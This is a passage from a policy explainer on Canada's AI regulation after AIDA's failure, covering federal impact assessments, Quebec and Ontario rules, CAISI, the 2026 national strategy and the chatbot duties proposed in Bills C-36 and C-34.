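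4. Before launch, it completes the questionnaire again to check that the answers match the system it actually built, and publishes the results.
5. It updates the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has risk questions worth up to 169 points and mitigation questions worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it can deduct 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system that scores 93 for risk, or 55% of the maximum, is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the department can reduce that score to about 79, or 47%, which moves the system to Level II.

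That drop has large consequences under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table shows the requirements in the April 2023 version, which the Treasury Board has since amended.

| Level | Score | Outside experts who must review the system | Notice to the public | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | The system | None |
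| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | Plain-language notice | The system | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | Notice, plus published documentation | A human | The department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | Notice, plus published documentation | A human | Treasury Board |

At the lowest level, the department publishes a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must give reasons to each person it refuses a benefit or service. Government of Canada guidance from 2025 still requires peer review for Level II and above.

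The system in the example could therefore make final decisions alone because the department's answers about mitigation earned 62 points. Some of those points reflect real safeguards, such as audit trails, but the department scores its own questionnaire. Under the instructions, it must also choose the lowest-scoring option whenever it does not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions but incautious for risk questions, where a department that knows little about a vendor's training data may get a lower risk score than one that asked.

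A department that breaks the directive faces internal consequences from the Treasury Board. Members of the public can challenge a decision through any existing appeal process or ask a court to review it, but they cannot complain to an AI regulator.

### Quebec and Ontario

Quebec has the clearest private-sector rule on automated decisions. Law 25, a 2021 reform of the province's privacy statutes, introduced the rule, which took effect on 22 September 2023. It applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision about someone exclusively by automated means. The business must tell the person this by the time it informs them of the decision. If the person asks, it must say what information it used, give the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and explain the right to correct the information. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who is in a position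 to review the decision. Public bodies in Quebec have similar duties.

The Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator, can impose penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Courts can impose fines of up to $25 million or 4%. The rule covers only decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing, so a business owes none of these explanations if an employee takes a genuine part in the decision, however much the employee relies on the software.

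Ontario's rule for private employers requires much less. Since 1 January 2026, an employer with at least 25 employees that uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants has had to say so in any public job posting. It does not have to name the product, describe how the tool works or tell rejected applicants their scores.

Ontario passed a broader law for its public sector, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, in November 2024. The Act would require public bodies, including hospitals, school boards and municipalities, to inform the public about their use of AI, adopt an accountability framework and manage the risks. Ontario brought the cyber security sections into force in January 2025 and left the AI sections for later. The AI sections have little practical effect without regulations that specify which bodies and uses they cover. Ontario ministries and provincial agencies must already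 follow an internal directive on the responsible use of AI, which took effect in December 2024.

### One screening tool, four employers

The amended AIDA would have classed recruitment software as high-impact in any business the Act covered. Today, an applicant's rights depend on who is hiring. Suppose a federal department, a private company in Quebec, a private company in Ontario with 200 employees, and a bank all use a tool that scores résumés out of 100 and automatically rejects everyone below 60.

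| Employer | Must it tell applicants about the tool? | Can a rejected applicant get an explanation? | Must it check the tool beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal department | Yes, from Level II | Yes, though perhaps only a general one at the lowest level | Yes, including for bias, and it must publish its impact assessment |
| Quebec company | Yes, because no human takes part in the rejection | Yes, on request, and can ask an employee to review the decision | It must assess the effects on privacy, but has no specific duty to test for bias |
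| Ontario company | Yes, in the job posting | No | No |
| Bank | It must explain why it collects applicants' information, but need not mention AI | No, though applicants can ask to see the information it holds about them | From May 2027, OSFI will expect a review unless the bank rates the risk as negligible |

All four must obey human rights law, so a woman who could prove that the tool scored her lower because of her sex would have a case against any of them. She would be most likely to find evidence at the federal department, which must publish its assessment, and probably least likely at the bank. Ontario's job-posting rule would not help her at the bank, even for a job in Toronto, because banks fall under federal employment law.

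Each employer might instead have a recruiter review the scores before sending the rejections. If the recruiter makes a real decision, the Quebec company no longer owes anyone an explanation. The federal department's duties stay the same because the directive also covers tools that only assist an official, and the federal guide lists résumé screening as an example. Applicants to the Canada Revenue Agency would not have that protection because the agency is outside the directive.

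Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) notes that the guideline covers all models, whatever their purpose, which would include hiring tools. But the bank also has some room for judgement. It could plausibly decide that unfairly rejecting applicants poses little financial risk to it, and exempt the tool from most of the process.

### The voluntary code and the safety institute

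None of these rules deals specifically with the most capable general-purpose models. Ottawa has two instruments that do, and neither is binding.

The first is a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or operate advanced generative AI, which François-Philippe Champagne launched in September 2023 to fill the gap until AIDA took effect. Companies that sign it commit to six aims:

- accountability, including a risk management system suited to the company's activities;
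- safety, including an assessment of foreseeable misuse;
- fairness, including checks on the quality of training data;
- transparency, including a free and reliable way to detect AI-generated content, initially audio and video;
- human oversight, including monitoring for harmful uses after release;
- robustness, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

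The code recommends more measures for developers than for companies that only operate a system, and more still if the system is open to the public. It recommends that developers have outsiders audit a public system before release.

By March 2025 the code had more than 40 signatories, including Cohere, BlackBerry, Telus, IBM and Mastercard. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not signed, so the code had little influence over the companies whose models most Canadians use. A signatory that breaks it faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. The code was a reasonable stopgap for a year or two, but Parliament never passed the law it was meant to precede.

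The second instrument is the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which the federal government launched in November 2024 with an initial budget of $50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises $50 million to expand the institute's work on tracking emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models".

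CAISI is an office within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, and other bodies do much of its research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity, runs projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council, a federal agency, runs projects that the government chooses. ISED's briefing note for the AI minister, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), describes CAISI's first year or so. The academic stream had funded ten small projects and two larger networks, one of them on fake evidence in the courts. The government stream had started 13 projects, on topics including deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents. CAISI had also tested models jointly with institutes in other countries and signed a cooperation agreement with Cohere.

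Its foreign partnerships have grown since then. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with its South Korean counterpart, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI* (2026). In October, Canada and Britain renewed their partnership, with more emphasis on sharing information about frontier risks and possibly coordinating evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

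This is useful work, but CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. When it opened, officials had not decided whether it would try to assess systems before release, The Logic reported. The government still features the institute prominently in its response to concerns about advanced AI. When asked at a conference in September 2026 whether AI posed an existential risk, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government took all risks seriously and had already done a lot, and pointed to the institute (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026).

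### What no present rule reaches

No Canadian law requires a developer to test whether a general-purpose AI model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A company that runs such tests anyway may keep results it dislikes to itself and release the model. Other rules do apply to AI. Health Canada reviews AI that qualifies as a medical device, and a company whose chatbot injured a child could face a lawsuit and perhaps a privacy investigation. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In February 2026, he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI) that "there is less regulation on AI than on sandwiches" (*Evidence*, 2026). This exaggerates as a description of all Canadian law, but he was largely right on his narrower point that companies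 do not have to test AI before selling it.

No Canadian rule requires companies to guard against losing control of an AI system while they are developing it or using it only internally. A business must report a serious breach of personal information to the Privacy Commissioner, but it has no equivalent duty to report a dangerous AI failure that exposes no personal information.

No specific safety standard applies to chatbots that encourage self-harm or emotional dependence, though Bill C-34 would change that. Companies are also under no general requirement to label AI-generated images, audio or text. In its 2026 strategy, the government promises work on watermarking and a certification scheme for trustworthy products, but Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy* found it unclear whether the government had prepared legislation for either.

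Harm spread thinly across many people is also hard to address under current law, because human rights and negligence cases usually need a victim who can show what a system did to them. No Canadian regulator would have clear authority to keep a frontier model off the market if the model appeared dangerous but had not yet hurt anyone, broken a privacy rule or misled a customer.

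## What has the federal government done since the Act failed?

After winning the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist, as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. Solomon took office in May, when no AI bill was before Parliament. In a speech that June, he said Ottawa would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on ensuring the economy benefited from AI. He has since suggested that he won't revive AIDA wholesale, as Hemmadi reported in *Canada’s AI task force is split* (2026).

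His policy has two main aims. One is adoption, meaning more businesses, public bodies and individuals using AI. The other is sovereignty, meaning that Canada has AI systems and data centres under its own law, so that a foreign government or company cannot cut it off. When the journalist Douglas Soltys asked in July 2026 why a government should promote one particular technology, Solomon compared access to AI with rural broadband, the public broadcaster and the pencils that governments once bought for schools (Soltys, *Q&A*, 2026). The comparison is a reasonable argument for spreading access, but not much of one for or against regulation, since Canada also licenses its broadcasters.

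### The task force and the 30-day consultation

In October 2025 the government began what it called a national sprint to prepare a new AI strategy. It appointed a task force of 28 people from business, universities and research organisations, and opened a 30-day public consultation that drew more than 11,300 responses, according to the Cultural Policy Hub, a research centre at OCAD University.

The task force members disagreed about regulation in their separate memos. Benjamin Bergen, then president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business lobby group, thought it was too late for Canadian rules to shape the most advanced models and too early to write rules for uses that did not yet exist. Daniel Debow, who chairs the advocacy group Build Canada, wanted Ottawa to apply existing laws and avoid new ones. If it had to regulate, he said, the rules should be light and ready within six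 months.

Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, also preferred to start from existing laws. She suggested a central unit to help each department write rules for its own sector, and an agreed list of the ways AI can go wrong, limited to risks people can observe and measure. Such a list would cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but it would be harder to apply to loss of control over a future system, which nobody can yet measure in the same way.

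Several academics wanted Parliament to act. Taylor Owen of McGill University called for a regulator that could audit and penalise social media platforms and consumer AI products. He also wanted the government to extend its planned privacy and online safety bills to AI, as Osman reported in *Members of AI task force call for safety regulations* (2026). Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, said people under 18 should not be able to use AI companions. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student at the University of Toronto, proposed banning some uses of AI, such as real-time biometric surveillance and judging guilt.

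The split was not simply between companies and universities. Wells also favoured giving government contracts to firms that met ethics and safety criteria, an incentive that businesses could accept. Cari Covent, a former executive at the retailer Canadian Tire, wanted a national system to track and investigate AI accidents. Shelly Bruce, the former head of the Communications Security Establishment, made some of the strictest proposals for large models. She wanted minimum security standards, independent assessments and compulsory reports of serious incidents and near misses.

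About 160 academics, lawyers and civil society groups signed an open letter complaining that the government's consultation was too short, its survey questions were leading, and its task force included nobody representing human rights or civil liberties. Some of them then started their own "people's consultation".

The government used AI to sort and summarise the 11,300 public responses. Michael Geist complained that the official summaries did not fully reflect what people had written. Few people will read all the responses, so the summaries largely determine what others think the public said. The government did publish the responses, so outsiders can check the summaries against them.

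### Solomon before ETHI

Solomon defended his approach before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI) on 5 February 2026. The chair said the committee had asked his office 11 times to send him. Members had voted for a two-hour appearance, but he stayed for one hour. According to the transcript, *Evidence, Number 026* (2026), Solomon argued that Canadians will not use AI unless they trust it, so protection is part of adoption and not an obstacle to it. He promised a privacy bill and cited CAISI and a pending bill against sexual deepfakes.

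He also told members that "sovereignty is a form of safety", because Canadian law can protect Canadians only if it applies to the systems they use. A domestic data centre does reduce the risk that a foreign government will demand the data or shut off the service. But Canadian ownership does not make a model less likely to deceive its users or help someone plan an attack.

The Conservative MP Michael Cooper challenged the sovereignty claim. Ottawa had given Cohere $240 million towards a data centre, and Cooper said the money had gone on to CoreWeave, an American company that would build and operate it. He asked twice whether the government had known this would happen. Solomon did not answer directly, replying that the investment was in Cohere, which keeps its headquarters, jobs and intellectual property in Canada, and that ministers should not tell chief executives how to run a business. The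 exchange showed how loosely the government uses the word "sovereignty", since a data centre can be in Canada and serve a Canadian company while a foreign company runs it.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois pressed Solomon on the consultation. Solomon confirmed that officials had used AI to summarise the public responses and said it had cut eight months of work to eight days. He added that the summaries had not determined the outcome and that his team had read all 28 task force reports themselves. When Thériault asked how many of the 160 signatories he had met, Solomon said he did not know who they were.

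Thériault then asked what the government would do about superintelligence. Solomon said that "our job is not to be cheerleaders or doomsayers" and that leading Canadian researchers disagreed. Two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned of severe dangers, while a third, Richard Sutton, has a different view. Thériault replied that experts agreed there was a risk but differed over how much time was left. He asked whether Solomon would support a pause in development and work with other countries on a common structure. Solomon did not say yes or no, but pointed to the $50 million for CAISI and to Bengio's work with it.

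Disagreement among experts is a fair reason to hesitate over a ban, but a weaker reason not to require safety tests, since tests are one way to find out who is right. Solomon's associate deputy minister, Mark Schaan, made a better case against a general law. He said it was open to debate whether Canada needed one, because sector regulators can deal with many harms. Officials who review medical devices, for example, can learn to assess devices that use AI. This approach works where a sector has a regulator, but a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector.

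### The June 2026 strategy

Solomon said in January that the strategy would come out by the end of March, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada did not publish it until 4 June, under the title *AI for All*. The strategy is not a law, so it creates no duties for companies or rights for anyone else.

The government's case for its AI policy begins with how few Canadian businesses use AI. In the year to mid-2025, 12% used it to produce goods or services, and the government wants 60% to do so by 2034. It blames the gap mainly on low trust in AI and poor knowledge of it. In one international survey, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. Half of Canadians see AI as a threat to humanity.

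The strategy also reports that 78% of businesses that do not use AI say they do not see how it would benefit what they sell, which complicates this explanation. Neither stronger safety rules nor a public awareness campaign would change that. If most businesses are not adopting AI because they see no use for it, the government cannot rely on adoption as its main reason for protecting people, and would have to justify safety rules by the harm they prevent.

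**Money.** The strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending, according to Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*. These are the main amounts:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Affordable computing power for small and medium-sized businesses | $700 million |
| A fund to help Canadian technology companies grow | $500 million |
| Regional programmes to help businesses adopt and sell AI | $500 million |
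| A first "AI mission", to improve health | $200 million |
| Two projects to link and use health data | $200 million |
| Turning research at the three national AI institutes into businesses | $130 million |
| CAISI | $50 million |
| Helping artists and other creators use AI | $50 million |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren | $30 million |

CAISI's share is about 2% of the total. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes that some of the strategy's measures were public before June. The government also relies on older programmes, including more than $2 billion for computing capacity and a $500 million scheme at the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada that finances AI tools for smaller companies.

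The growth fund would sometimes let the federal government buy shares in promising AI companies, and the government also plans to be an important customer for them. Critics of AIDA objected to having the industry department both promote and regulate AI. Owning shares would give the government an even more direct interest in these companies' success, which strengthens the case for putting any future AI regulator outside that department.

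The government says it will build a public supercomputer by 2031, give every college and university student access to "trusted AI agents", and raise the number of federally funded AI research chairs from 130 to nearly 200. It also expects AI to create jobs, though the strategy gives the number as "up to 250,000" in one place and "over 250,000" in another.

On safety, the strategy promises a certification programme for trustworthy AI products and more work on AI standards. The government also says it will "proactively work with frontier AI companies" to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats. This is the closest the strategy comes to a policy on frontier models, and it depends on the companies' cooperation. The government does not say what it would do if a company refused.

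The strategy commits to new binding rules only on privacy and online safety. The government introduced bills on both, C-36 and C-34, within two weeks. It will also continue to review the law on how federal institutions handle personal information, but it gives no date for a bill.

The outcome is closer to what the task force's business members had asked for, with some exceptions:

| Task force proposal | Who made it | What the government has done |
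|---|---|---|
| Do not revive AIDA | Debow | Has not introduced a general AI bill |
| A trust label for generative AI tools | Olivier Blais, co-founder of the consultancy Moov AI | Promised a certification programme |
| A regulator for social media and consumer AI | Owen | Proposed one for social media and chatbots in Bill C-34 |
| Security standards and independent assessments for large or widely used models | Bruce | Promised to work with companies and to expand CAISI's evaluations |
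| Compulsory reports of serious incidents and near misses | Bruce | Mentioned incident reporting in the strategy, but did not commit to requiring it |
| Bans on specific uses | Adeyemi | Did not include any in the strategy |

Reaction to the strategy focused on its gaps. Baxter (2026) of The Canadian Press described it as light on timelines and details in *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*. Conservatives and independent experts also found it "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. The criticism is fairest on safety, because the strategy gives a percentage and a year for business adoption but no comparable target for testing models or reducing harm.

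### Bill C-36 and automated decisions

Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the privacy bill, on 15 June 2026. It would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and replace the main part of PIPEDA, the current privacy law for business. The Government of Canada (2026) justified the bill by noting that the current law is more than 25 years old and predates deepfakes and the wide use of AI. According to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), the bill is the third such attempt in six years, after bills in 2020 and 2022 died before becoming law.

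The law firm WeirFoulds described AI regulation as "unbundled" from the bill. The bill contains no successor to AIDA, so it has no category of high-impact system and no AI-specific offences. It does cover automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps to make them. A business would have to disclose that it uses such a system and explain its decisions to the people they affect. The Logic gives credit scores and mortgages as examples. These duties largely continue the privacy half of Bill C-27, which would also have required businesses to disclose automated decisions, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted.

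If a bank used software to refuse a mortgage, Bill C-36 would entitle the applicant to an explanation, which current federal privacy law does not specifically do. She might learn that the software had relied on a debt she had since repaid, and could then ask the bank to correct its records. The bill would be less useful if the software were biased against a whole group, because one person's explanation rarely reveals a pattern across thousands of applicants. AIDA would have addressed such bias more directly by requiring businesses to assess and reduce the risk of biased output.

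Bill C-36 would change enforcement more than it would change the duties. According to The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the bill would move oversight of businesses from the Privacy Commissioner, who cannot issue orders or impose penalties, to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission with a dedicated privacy commissioner and division. The new commission would also enforce the online safety rules in Bill C-34.

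According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the commission could impose an administrative penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum for certain offences would be $25 million or 5%. A company with gross global revenue of $1 billion could therefore face a penalty of up to $30 million, or up to $50 million for an offence. AIDA had the same upper limits for companies.

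In creating the new commission, Bill C-36 also drops the proposed privacy tribunal, the issue that stalled Bill C-27. The Conservatives had wanted the tribunal's powers to go to the Privacy Commissioner, but the new bill does not do that either. That may start a new argument over whether an experienced watchdog should lose its private-sector role to a body that does not yet exist. Experts are already divided over the plan, according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*.

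The bill has reached second reading in the House of Commons, but the Parliament of Canada had recorded no debate at that stage by late July, when MPs were on their summer break. Even if it passes, businesses may have years to prepare. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Geist's estimate that the law would take effect in about 2030. A mortgage applicant might therefore wait about eight years after Bill C-27 was introduced for a right that both bills contained.

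### The consultation on AI transparency

In July 2026 the government opened a consultation on AI transparency, which the strategy had promised to work on further. The strategy's aim for transparency is to help people tell when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at something AI has made. One method is watermarking, in which a developer adds a signal to an image, recording or text so that software can later identify it as AI-generated. Watermarks help most when all the large developers use them, but they are less effective against someone who deliberately removes the signal or uses a model that never added one.

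The consultation has not yet led to a labelling requirement. The government had already proposed one in its 2023 amendments to AIDA.

### Commitments abroad

At the ETHI hearing, Thériault also asked whether the strategy would lay the groundwork for an international AI treaty. Schaan replied with examples of existing cooperation: Canada's work on AI-generated content in an international network of safety institutes, an agreement with Germany that includes safety research, and support for researchers outside government. None of these is a treaty or limits what a company may build.

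The agreement with Germany has since become central to the government's foreign policy on AI. The two countries launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share computing infrastructure, research and AI models, and Canada wants to bring in more members. They also plan to agree on common standards for evaluating AI, which could eventually matter for safety because developers would find it harder to ignore a test that several countries used. For now, the alliance's purpose is mainly economic, which is to reduce its members' dependence on the largest foreign technology companies.

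Carney has also proposed an international technology stability board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board monitors risks to the world's financial system and recommends standards, but these have no legal force until national governments adopt them. A technology board on the same model could warn of dangers and press members to act, but Canada would still need its own law to bind a developer. The proposal commits Canada only to trying to persuade other countries to join.

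In September 2026, 20 countries issued a joint statement on AI at the United Nations. The statement has some political weight, since a government that signs one can expect questions if it later does the opposite. But it is not a treaty, and no Canadian court could enforce it. Even a treaty generally changes the rules for companies in Canada only after Parliament or a province passes a law to implement it.

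The government's more concrete commitment is funding. Canada and Germany are to provide up to $300 million for LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. LawZero is trying to build AI that is safe by design and can oversee the autonomous agents that companies release. The maximum is six times CAISI's promised funding under the strategy, although Germany would share the cost.

Bengio set up LawZero as a non-profit to protect its research from commercial and political pressure. Public funding reduces the commercial pressure, but an organisation that depends on two governments may find it harder to criticise them. Even if LawZero succeeds, no Canadian law would require developers to use what it builds.

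## What would Bill C-34 require of AI chatbot companies?

Bill C-34 would create Canada's first federal duties specifically for AI chatbots. When Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced the bill in June, the Government of Canada (2026) argued that existing laws respond to harm after it happens and that very little requires online services to prevent it.

Most of the public debate has been about social media, especially the plan to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. That age limit would not apply to chatbots. A 14-year-old who lost her Instagram account could still use ChatGPT, where her protection would depend on the bill's separate chatbot rules.

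### The deaths behind the chatbot rules

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old from Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her family later found that she had discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. A lawsuit has since alleged that the chatbot played a part in her death, but this has not been proven.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated whether to alert the police. The company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk, its threshold at the time, and contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. It then found that the attacker had opened a second account.

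The public evidence does not show whether the conversations influenced the attack. It is also unclear whether a call to police in June 2025 would have prevented it, since officers had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns. But the case showed that a private company could decide alone, under its own rules, whether to alert police.

The government reconvened its expert group on online safety from March to May 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The bill followed in June. An earlier online harms bill, which died in January 2025, had no rules for chatbots. At committee, Miller cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of what online hate can lead to, howardalaw reported.

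### Which chatbots would it cover?

The text at first reading, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), defines a chatbot service as an AI system that meets five conditions:

- it communicates over the internet;
- the public in Canada can reach it through a website or app;
- it converses in ordinary language and adapts its human-like responses to the user;
- people could use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy;
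- nobody has fully scripted its answers in advance.

The fourth condition depends on what people could do with a chatbot, regardless of what its maker intended. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would therefore almost certainly qualify alongside companion apps. A bank's customer service bot might qualify too if it runs on a large language model, although cabinet could exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose. The definition would exclude tools that a company provides only to its own staff and models that people download and run offline.

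Even then, the duties apply only to a "regulated" chatbot service. A service becomes regulated if it reaches a user threshold, which cabinet would set later. Cabinet could also designate a smaller service that poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. This matters because a companion app used by a few thousand lonely teenagers could be more dangerous than an office assistant with millions of users.

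### Seven types of harmful content

The bill's term "harmful content" covers:

1. intimate images shared without consent, including realistic AI-made ones;
2. content that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor;
3. content that induces a child to self-harm, disordered eating or suicide;
4. content used to bully a child;
5. content that foments hatred;
6. content that incites violence;
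7. terrorism or violent extremism content.

The same list applies to social media and chatbots, but some types of content on it fit chatbots better than others. The first type would cover realistic sexual deepfakes like those Grok produced. Bullying is harder to apply, because the definition requires a reasonable suspicion that someone communicated the content to threaten, intimidate or humiliate a child. If a chatbot composes an insult unprompted, it is unclear whose purpose counts.

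The third type protects only people under 18. If a chatbot urged a 24-year-old to end her life, its messages would not count as "harmful content" of this type, though other parts of the bill would apply.

### What acting responsibly means

The duty to act responsibly sounds open-ended, but a company would satisfy it by complying with a list of specific sections and any orders to share data with researchers. These are the main requirements:

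- **Content.** The company must take adequate measures to mitigate the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content.
- **Crises.** If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must break off immediately and direct the user to a crisis service.
- **Behaviour.** The company must mitigate the risk that the chatbot poses as a human, gives advice while posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional, or encourages suicide or serious violence. It must do the same for manipulative techniques that build an emotional attachment and may lead a user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality.
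- **Help for users.** The company must publish guidelines, let users report problems and name a contact person for their concerns.

Bill C-34 would require a company to have adequate measures to reduce the risk of its chatbot posing as a human, so a single conversation in which the chatbot claimed to be a person would not necessarily break the law. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this rule as a prohibition, which is slightly stronger than the bill's wording. The crisis rule is stricter, because the measures must cause the chatbot to interrupt the conversation.

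Every regulated service would have to protect children by including design features the new regulator specifies, such as parental controls. A chatbot that provides access to pornography would also have to check users' ages. The bill defines pornography as visual, so this requirement would not apply to a chatbot whose only erotic content is text.

Bill C-34 would not require social media platforms to address harmful content with measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression". The equivalent duty for chatbots has no such limit. The regulator would still have to consider freedom of expression when writing rules, but a chatbot company deciding how much to block would have less statutory protection for expression to rely on.

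### Crisis referrals and calls to the police

The bill sets different thresholds for interrupting a conversation and for involving the police.

| | Referral to a crisis service | Report to the RCMP |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone | Content gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person |
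| Does it cover a risk of suicide alone? | Yes | No |
| Must the company act? | Yes | No, though the regulator must issue guidelines on when it should |
| Must the danger be imminent? | No | The bill does not require it; the guidelines would settle the circumstances |

A company would have to disclose its criteria for notifying the police, if it has any, and how often it notified them. The minister would have to start a review of the Act within three years of the review provision taking effect. The report on that review would have to include a recommendation on whether to make notifying the police compulsory.

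If these rules had applied in June 2025, OpenAI would have had guidelines to consult, and they might well have set a lower threshold than a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI could still have lawfully decided not to call the police. The crisis rule would have required ChatGPT to interrupt the conversation if the attacker had expressed an intention to hurt someone, but a violent story might not have counted. Parliament would therefore be responding to Tumbler Ridge mainly with guidance and disclosure, and postponing a decision on a legal duty to report.

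### One conversation about suicide

Suppose a 19-year-old student has confided in a large, regulated chatbot every evening for two months. One night she writes that she no longer wants to be alive.

1. The chatbot must stop the conversation immediately and direct her to a service that suits her situation, is available at that moment and lets her reach a human being. Canada's 9-8-8 helpline, which takes calls and texts at any hour, would probably qualify.
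2. The company must already have adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages suicide, passes itself off as a therapist or manipulates her into relying on it instead of her friends.
3. If the chatbot carries on as though nothing had happened, she can report the failure to the company. It must confirm that it received the report, but need not tell her what it did about it. A social media platform would have to tell her the outcome.
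4. She can also write to the regulator, as could her parents. The regulator could use this information to investigate the company, but it would not have to rule on her case, and the bill provides no compensation.
5. The company must include her report in the figures it gives the regulator.

The police guidelines would not apply because she has not threatened anyone else. If she were 17, anything the chatbot wrote in favour of suicide could also count as harmful content.

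The bill does not specify how long the interruption must last. A chatbot might give her the number and resume its previous tone a minute later, which would defeat much of the purpose. Refusing to talk further could also harm her if she has nobody else to talk to that night. The regulator could settle this in regulations. It would also need to define "expresses", because a novelist drafting a scene and a man describing a crisis he survived ten years ago may both use words that a cautious company would treat as an emergency.

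### Digital safety plans

Each regulated service would need a digital safety plan, in effect a recurring report. The company would describe the service's risks, its measures to address them, how well those measures work and how it determined that. It would also report the resources it devotes to compliance, the number of problems users flagged and what it did about them. The company would file the plan with the regulator and publish it, but could remove trade secrets and confidential technical information from the public version.

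Under the bill, chatbot companies could operate without the regulator first approving their plans. The regulator would use the plans afterwards to judge compliance, so its judgment would depend heavily on how candid companies were, although a false or misleading statement to the regulator could lead to a penalty.

Companies would also have to summarise their research on harmful content, harmful behaviour and design features that pose a risk of significant harm. The summaries could reveal, for example, an internal study showing that a chatbot's friendly persona made some users more isolated. The requirement also gives companies a reason not to commission such studies, since the bill does not require new research.

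Accredited research and educational organisations could ask the regulator to order access to the data behind a plan, except for users' conversations. An applicant's primary purpose must be research or education, which would probably rule out campaign groups.

### The Digital Safety Commission

The regulator would be a new Digital Safety Commission with three to five full-time members appointed by cabinet. The Commission could summon witnesses, demand documents and send inspectors, who would need consent or a warrant to enter a building. It could order a company to do whatever is necessary to comply with the Act, including stopping an activity, and have the Federal Court enforce the order. Bill C-36 would add data protection to the Commission's role.

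If Bill C-34 passed in spring 2027, it might produce no rules or orders until autumn 2028, based on the government's estimate of 12 to 18 months or more, which Geist cited. Cabinet would decide when each provision took effect. Some enforcement could start earlier, because the chairperson could legally exercise all the Commission's powers alone until two other members took office.

The maximum administrative penalty for a company is $10 million or 3% of its corporate group's gross global revenue in the previous year, whichever is greater. Each day a violation continues counts as a new violation.

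If a software update disabled a chatbot's crisis referrals for three days, and the company's group had global revenue of $4 billion the previous year, the maximum penalty would be 3% of that revenue, or $120 million, for each day, for a total of $360 million. For a start-up with revenue of $50 million, 3% would be $1.5 million, which is less than $10 million, so the maximum would be $10 million a day.

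The actual penalty would probably be far lower. The Commission must consider the nature of the violation, the company's record and its ability to pay, and the penalty's stated purpose is to secure compliance, not to punish. A company that proved it had exercised due diligence would not be liable. Start-ups have more reason to worry about the formula, because three days at the maximum would cost this start-up 60% of its annual revenue.

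The bill would make it a criminal offence to defy, obstruct or mislead the Commission, though failing to prevent harm would not itself be an offence. If the larger company ignored an order to restore the referrals, a court could fine it up to 5% of revenue, or $200 million, after conviction on indictment (the procedure for more serious cases). The authorities would have to choose between a penalty and a prosecution for the same act.

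### How much should Parliament decide itself?

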